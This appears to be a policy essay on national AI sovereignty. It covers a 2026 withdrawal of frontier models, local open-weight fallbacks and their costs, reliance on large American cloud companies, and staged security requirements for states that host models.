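A country that follows this advice will get its best AI from abroad, and a foreign government may be able to switch it off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats this as a danger to national cyber defence. Its main evidence is the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and British users had no more protection than anyone else. Customers who used the models through other cloud companies also lost them, because the American order behind the withdrawal applied to the developer.

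Woodward and Rogoyski expect the danger to grow as attackers use stronger AI. A country could lose access to the best models for defence while its enemies kept using open-weight ones. They estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and conclude that almost no other state could train its own leading models.

They recommend local inference instead. A government would keep its own copy of an open-weight model, with enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching to it from the foreign service. For normal use, organisations would have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first, does not need the newest model.

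This case is persuasive, but it supports a local copy of an open-weight model more than a local copy of a closed one. The June order would have cut off even a copy of Fable 5 in the ministry's own city, because it covered access by foreigners everywhere and, under the controls recommended here, the developer would hold the keys. A closed model can keep running without its developer's permission only if its keys are in the country, which makes the model much easier to steal.

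The smallest useful fallback may be fairly cheap. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 a chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million. This figure excludes spare machines, staff and the higher unit cost of a small site, and one such system could not serve a whole government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national inference service would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

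Open-weight models also carry political risks. The House committees report that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Washington has debated restrictions on Chinese models. A saved copy keeps working if a download site closes, but a ministry still has to follow the licence and test the model for planted behaviour. A ministry that prefers an American model could use Amazon Ergo, but it would be about three months further behind than with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

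Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guaranteed access. An agreement could require published reasons for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation. It could also keep the service open to national cyber agencies, hospitals and power companies while other users lost it. They doubt that such promises are ever fully credible, which is a reason to have a fallback as well as an agreement. They point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

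They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single withdrawal, and access returned within three weeks. Three weeks without a chatbot might inconvenience a tax office, but a cyber team that relied on the model to deal with an attack could face much greater damage. The cyber team should therefore be among the first to get a local fallback.

### The advantage to large American cloud companies

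Strict security rules favour companies that are already large. If audits, guards and a monitoring team cost an operator $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 50% of revenue for a local company with revenue of $10 million, but 0.5% for a cloud company with revenue of $1 billion. The American rules described earlier also give easier terms to companies headquartered in the United States. Brookings' work on where to build data centres has funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, although Brookings attributes the views in it to the authors alone.

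A ministry with only one approved operator has good reason to worry, because it has little power over prices and that operator is subject to American orders wherever its machines are. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding that national data centres built to escape American cloud companies mostly shift the dependence to another part of the American technology supply chain. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions may alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers.

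Governments can publish one set of security tests and apply it to every operator. Lowering the standards for local companies would be a poor way to include them, because the risk of theft does not depend on who owns the building. A local company that detects a slow theft of model weights within a day should qualify ahead of a well-known one that takes a month. Governments could also pay for small operators' first audit, accept one audit for several customers, and let local companies run the building, guards and network while the developer controls the model software.

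Large cloud companies will keep some advantage because they can move administrators between countries, replace a suspicious machine quickly and spread the cost of a good security team over hundreds of sites. Those abilities matter enough to justify a short list of operators for a closed model that is still well ahead of freely available ones, but they aren't needed for an open-weight model that answers questions about library opening hours.

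### How a state can become a safer host

A government that wants to host more models and workloads should probably spend first on ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a pound spent on the basic security of essential services almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. Basic security includes security keys for officials, prompt updates, tested backups and someone to read the logs. These measures protect tax and health systems whether or not an AI company comes.

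Outside monitoring can start before a country has enough specialists of its own. A regional cyber agency or a foreign security company would receive copies of the site's logs and watch its outgoing traffic day and night. The United States has supported national monitoring in Bulgaria and promised to do so in Costa Rica. The outside team could become a route for intruders, as the supplier reportedly did at the African Union. The team should therefore be able to see alerts and cut the outgoing connection, but not log in to the machines or read the model.

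Permission to host can then grow in stages, each depending on evidence from the site.

| Stage | What the country hosts | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; ministries use remote access | Security keys on every ministry account with access |
| 2 | Unmodified open-weight models and public tests | Prompt updates, signed model files, tested backups and a night-time contact who answers |
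| 3 | Open-weight models fine-tuned on ministry records | Outside testers fail to copy an adapter, and a reported stolen password stops working within an hour |
| 4 | Closed models that free ones have nearly matched | Two yearly audits without a serious unresolved fault, SL3 defences and a legal agreement on seizure |

Users' questions can contain secrets even at the second stage, so the ministry should begin with public information. The timing and number of audits are suggestions. Someone other than the operator should choose the auditor, who should carry out the tests, some of them unannounced, and publish at least a summary. A site that fails a test should go back a stage until the fault is fixed. A state that promptly discloses a breach should not lose its place for that alone, or governments will learn to hide breaches.

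Several small states can also share one site. If five governments split the cost of a $100 million inference centre equally, each pays $20 million, and they need one good security team instead of five. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Europe's shared supercomputers as a model, and to a supercomputer in India with Emirati finance and American chips. The partners should put the site in the member state with the best record of detecting intruders and convicting insiders, even if another has cheaper electricity.

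A shared site is still in a foreign country for most of its users. They would need an agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg to protect their records from the host's courts, and separate keys so that one ministry's stolen password does not expose another's adapter. Putting so much in one place also makes the site a more attractive target. The partners could keep an encrypted copy of each adapter in a second member state, along with enough chips for emergency services.

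The other attainable measures cost less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning a model for a national language would cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that independent testing and trained staff would cost tens of millions a year. The staff are useful at every stage, because even a country that relies entirely on remote access has to judge whether the model it rents is any good.
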